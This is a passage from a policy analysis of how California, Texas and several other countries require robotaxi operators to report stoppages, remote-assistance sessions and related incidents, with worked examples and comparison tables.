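The CPUC's rules come closest to measuring the delays that remote assistance causes. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Decision 24-11-002) expanded the reports that companies file on paid and pilot passenger services. The CPUC announced the decision on 7 November 2024 as a way to inform the public about cars that get stuck (CPUC, 2024).

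A stoppage event is a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside assistance, which includes advice from a remote assistant. If a car waits three minutes at traffic cones for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on, the stop therefore belongs in the CPUC's data, though it is missing from the DMV's.

Waymo objected to this definition in September 2024, before the commission adopted it. It argued that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that a car needed the assistance it received. For example, a car stopped behind a delivery van requests advice, an assistant answers after 125 seconds, and the car pulls out. The answer may have freed the car, or the car might have found its way around the van five seconds later without help.

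The objection is valid, because "cannot proceed" refers to what would have happened without help, which a log does not record. Waymo also says that its software resolves most requests before an agent answers, so some overcounting is plausible. But the commission could easily avoid the problem by counting stops of 120 seconds or more during which a help session was open. Companies could take both facts directly from their records. The total would then measure delay during remote assistance, whether or not the car could have proceeded without help.

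The 120-second threshold has a larger effect on what the reports contain. If 1,000 cars each wait 115 seconds in a lane, they block traffic for a total of almost 32 hours, but the company reports no stoppage events. If the company reported the distribution of waiting times, the regulator would see these delays as well as the longest ones.

The commission's rules cover passenger services, so they do not apply to driverless trucks or parcel vans. According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements. A robotaxi company in California must therefore count the same stop under two definitions, while a delivery company uses only the DMV's.

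The two agencies also enforce their rules differently. The DMV can suspend a permit if a company submits misleading data. Shepardson reported that Cruise agreed in June 2024 to pay the CPUC $112,500, the maximum penalty, for failing to give it prompt and complete information about the October 2023 crash. A fine of that size was not much of a deterrent for a company with Cruise's funding, and losing permission to operate was far more costly.

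### Five events under each regime

The table shows which reports would include each of five events involving a commercial robotaxi in California. The disengagement column shows which events the old rules would have covered if the same car had been a driverless test vehicle.

| Event | Federal crash order | Old disengagement reports | DMV since April 2026 | CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant answers a question in five seconds | No | No | No | No |
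| The car waits three minutes for an answer, then drives on | No | No | No | Yes, if it could not have proceeded alone |
| Staff retrieve the car from a traffic lane after ten minutes | No | Yes, if they switched off autonomous mode | Yes, as an immobilization | Yes |
| An assistant gives a wrong answer, without a crash | No | No | Only if a police officer issues a notice | Only if it leads to a citation or a long stop |
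| The car is in a crash that injures someone | Yes | Only if autonomous mode ended | Yes | Yes |

Five-second answers from remote staff are probably by far the most common of these events, but no reporting rules cover them. At the rate Cruise gave in 2023, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have 200,000 to 250,000 remote sessions in that time. It is reasonable not to require a report on each one, because a quick answer that keeps a car moving does no harm. But without the total, a regulator cannot tell how much a fleet depends on its remote centre, or how badly a network failure would affect it.

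A more serious problem is that remote assistants' wrong answers can go unreported. Even when a notice or citation reaches a regulator, it describes what the car did and need not mention an assistant. A company that found 50 dangerous answers in its own reviews would have no routine duty to report them if the cars avoided crashes and the police saw nothing. The company could fix the problem privately, but its competitors would not learn from the mistake and the regulator could not check the fix.

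Aviation regulators face a similar difficulty with near misses, and many use confidential reporting to learn about them. Confidential reporting would also suit remote assistance well, because assistants and their supervisors often know about errors that nobody outside the centre could detect.

### The power failure under the new definitions

The number of events an operator must report depends heavily on the definition, as the San Francisco power failure of December 2025 shows. Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events ended in retrieval. Waymo says some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic. The DMV's definition excludes those cars because they were not in an active travel lane.

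If the DMV's new rules had been in force, at most 63 of the 1,593 stops in the CPUC's report would have counted as immobilizations. The counts differ because the DMV's definition covers only cars that needed a person to come and move them, while the CPUC's also includes cars that eventually moved on their own.

The CPUC's figure is much more informative for judging the remote centre. The centre was slow to answer that evening, but the DMV's definition would have left out most of the cars it kept waiting, because they were in working order and drove on once they had an answer.

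Even the CPUC's figure does not show the cause, because neither agency's regular reports include the number of requests. Hourly session counts and waiting times would have shown the queue forming. Waymo's new internal alert detects this kind of surge, so the company already monitors the relevant numbers.

The new rules also address the long waits on Waymo's emergency line that evening by requiring companies to answer within 30 seconds. A dispatcher who waits too long can complain to the DMV, but companies do not have to report their actual answering times regularly. SFMTA had pointed out this omission six months before the power failure.

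### What stays confidential

A regulator can receive a report without the public seeing it. Under the DMV's rules, a company submits a second version of its application or data with confidential business information removed. It must justify each removal, and only the edited version may be open to public-records requests. In their letters to Markey, companies have called trigger conditions, response times and staffing methods confidential, so the public version may lack the most useful parts of a safety case.

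Waymo claims confidentiality for its stoppage data too. It states in a footnote to its January filing that releasing the total for the power failure does not waive its claim over the same data in its quarterly reports "or any other context". The public therefore has a count for the evening of the power failure but none for an ordinary Saturday to compare it with.

This weakens Waymo's argument that routine traffic conditions may have caused some of the 1,593 stops. If they did, its reports for normal days should show similar stops, and publishing those reports would support its case.

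San Francisco's agencies have argued for several years that operators should disclose more. In joint comments to the CPUC, SFMTA and other city agencies said existing reports "leave large gaps" in what regulators and the public understand. In its 2025 letter to the DMV, SFMTA asked for public reports with the location of every event, and for mileage by county and large city. Without locations, a statewide average can hide a problem in one city. For example, if a fleet drives a tenth of its miles in San Francisco and has ten immobilizations per million miles there and one per million elsewhere, its statewide rate is only 1.9 per million.

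Operators can report a quarterly total of help requests without creating the security and privacy risks that justify keeping some details private. A map of every place where cars request help could show an attacker where to strand them, and video from a help session may show passengers or passers-by.

### Whether to publish how often vehicles ask

Senator Markey's office (2026) listed the companies' refusal to disclose this figure as its first finding. Markey argues that companies that promise to eliminate human error should be honest about how much they rely on human help. Brooks and Marcus also consider human help central to judging the technology.

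Cities also need to know how a fleet will behave when many vehicles request help at once, however autonomous the cars are. An outside engineer could use the normal request rate, the average handling time and the number of assistants on duty to estimate how large a surge the centre can absorb. San Francisco had none of these figures before the power failure.

The companies reply that rates are not comparable and that disclosing them would reveal trade secrets. But a regulator can write a common definition, as the CPUC did in its rule on stoppages. The trade secrecy claim is less convincing because companies have for years filed public disengagement reports, which competitors could also read.

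The strongest objection is that reporting requests for remote assistance could give companies an incentive to reduce them. Koopman warns that cars become less safe if managers press engineers to do this, and the DMV abandoned disengagement reports partly because they made cautious companies look worse. A public ranking by requests per mile would have the same flaw, and the two imaginary fleets in this table show how that could happen.

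| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions opened | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Sessions a person answered | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Answers that changed the car's plan | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Waits of over a minute in a traffic lane | 200 | 1,500 |

Fleet A opens five times as many sessions as Fleet B, but its cars request help early and usually resolve the problem alone. Fleet B's cars request help late, need a different plan three times as often and block traffic far more. A newspaper that had only the first row would call Fleet A the worse fleet. If Fleet A's managers responded to that headline by making their cars request help later, all the other figures could get worse.

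The example supports publishing several figures together rather than none. Any one figure can mislead on its own. Answers that change the car's plan become rarer if hurried assistants approve everything, and long waits become rarer if cars take more risks instead of requesting help. A regulator would also need an error rate from a sample of recorded sessions, because Chow's trade-off means that a fall in requests is an improvement only if mistakes have not risen.

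The time cars spend stopped in traffic lanes waiting for remote help is probably the best figure to publish first. A company can reduce it by hiring more assistants, improving its software or having cars request help sooner, all of which help the public. The main way to cheat is to let cars proceed when uncertain instead of waiting, which should eventually show up in crash reports and traffic notices. The number of remote assistance sessions is riskier to publish as a headline figure but still useful to a regulator. Companies could report it in confidence, and the regulator could publish a yearly average with an explanation.

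### Bills in Congress and the rules in Texas

Markey's office said the bill he promised in March 2026 would also contain "robust reporting requirements", but the announcement did not specify what companies would have to report. The bill would supply the figure that all seven companies withheld only if it required them to count every remote assistance session, rather than just report crashes involving remote assistance.

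The transport bill that a House committee advanced in May takes a narrower approach, restricting where remote staff for driverless commercial vehicles may work. This restriction could make it easier for US investigators to interview an assistant after a crash, but it would not give them data on how often trucks request help.

Federal reporting rules matter most in states that collect little data themselves. Texas has required companies to obtain state authorisation for driverless commercial service since May 2026, under a 2025 law (SB 2807). A company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The Texas DMV can restrict or suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

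The Texas law does not require regular reports on stops or remote assistance. Tesla and Waymo had more than 2,800 driverless vehicles registered in the state in mid-November. The operator of a vehicle that waits three minutes in a lane in Austin has no routine duty to tell the state, but would have to report the same wait to the CPUC if it happened during passenger service in San Francisco.

### Germany, Britain, Japan and China

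In Germany, section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes. The data include how many alternative manoeuvres the supervisor approved and when, the transmission delay, and any commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can collect these records to check that the vehicle is operating safely.

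A German regulator could therefore calculate how often vehicles needed approval for a manoeuvre, and check whether slow approvals coincided with poor connections. The records would leave out requests that a vehicle resolved before the supervisor acted. The law gives the authority access to the records but does not require it to publish the results. German fleets are much smaller than those in the United States and China, so nobody yet knows how well this works with thousands of vehicles.

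Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys in which nobody in the vehicle has to drive. The operator must detect and deal with problems during the trip, which in practice means running or hiring a remote centre. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Such an offence could cover omissions like Cruise's in 2023. The Act leaves later regulations to set most of the details of what operators must report, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

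Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023 if the operator has a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who may be in the vehicle or at a remote site with equipment for watching it. After a crash, the supervisor must call the emergency services and send someone to the scene. This duty would have mattered in the Cruise crash, when a bystander made the emergency call. Japan relies more on approving the operator's plan and assigning duties to a named person than on counting requests for remote assistance.

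China's 2023 transport guidelines require a vehicle to save data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or a failure of the driving system, including any remote commands it received. That is three times California's minimum and would usually cover a whole help session. An investigator could then see whether a remote instruction had contributed to the crash, but an instruction that caused no crash or system failure would not trigger the recording.
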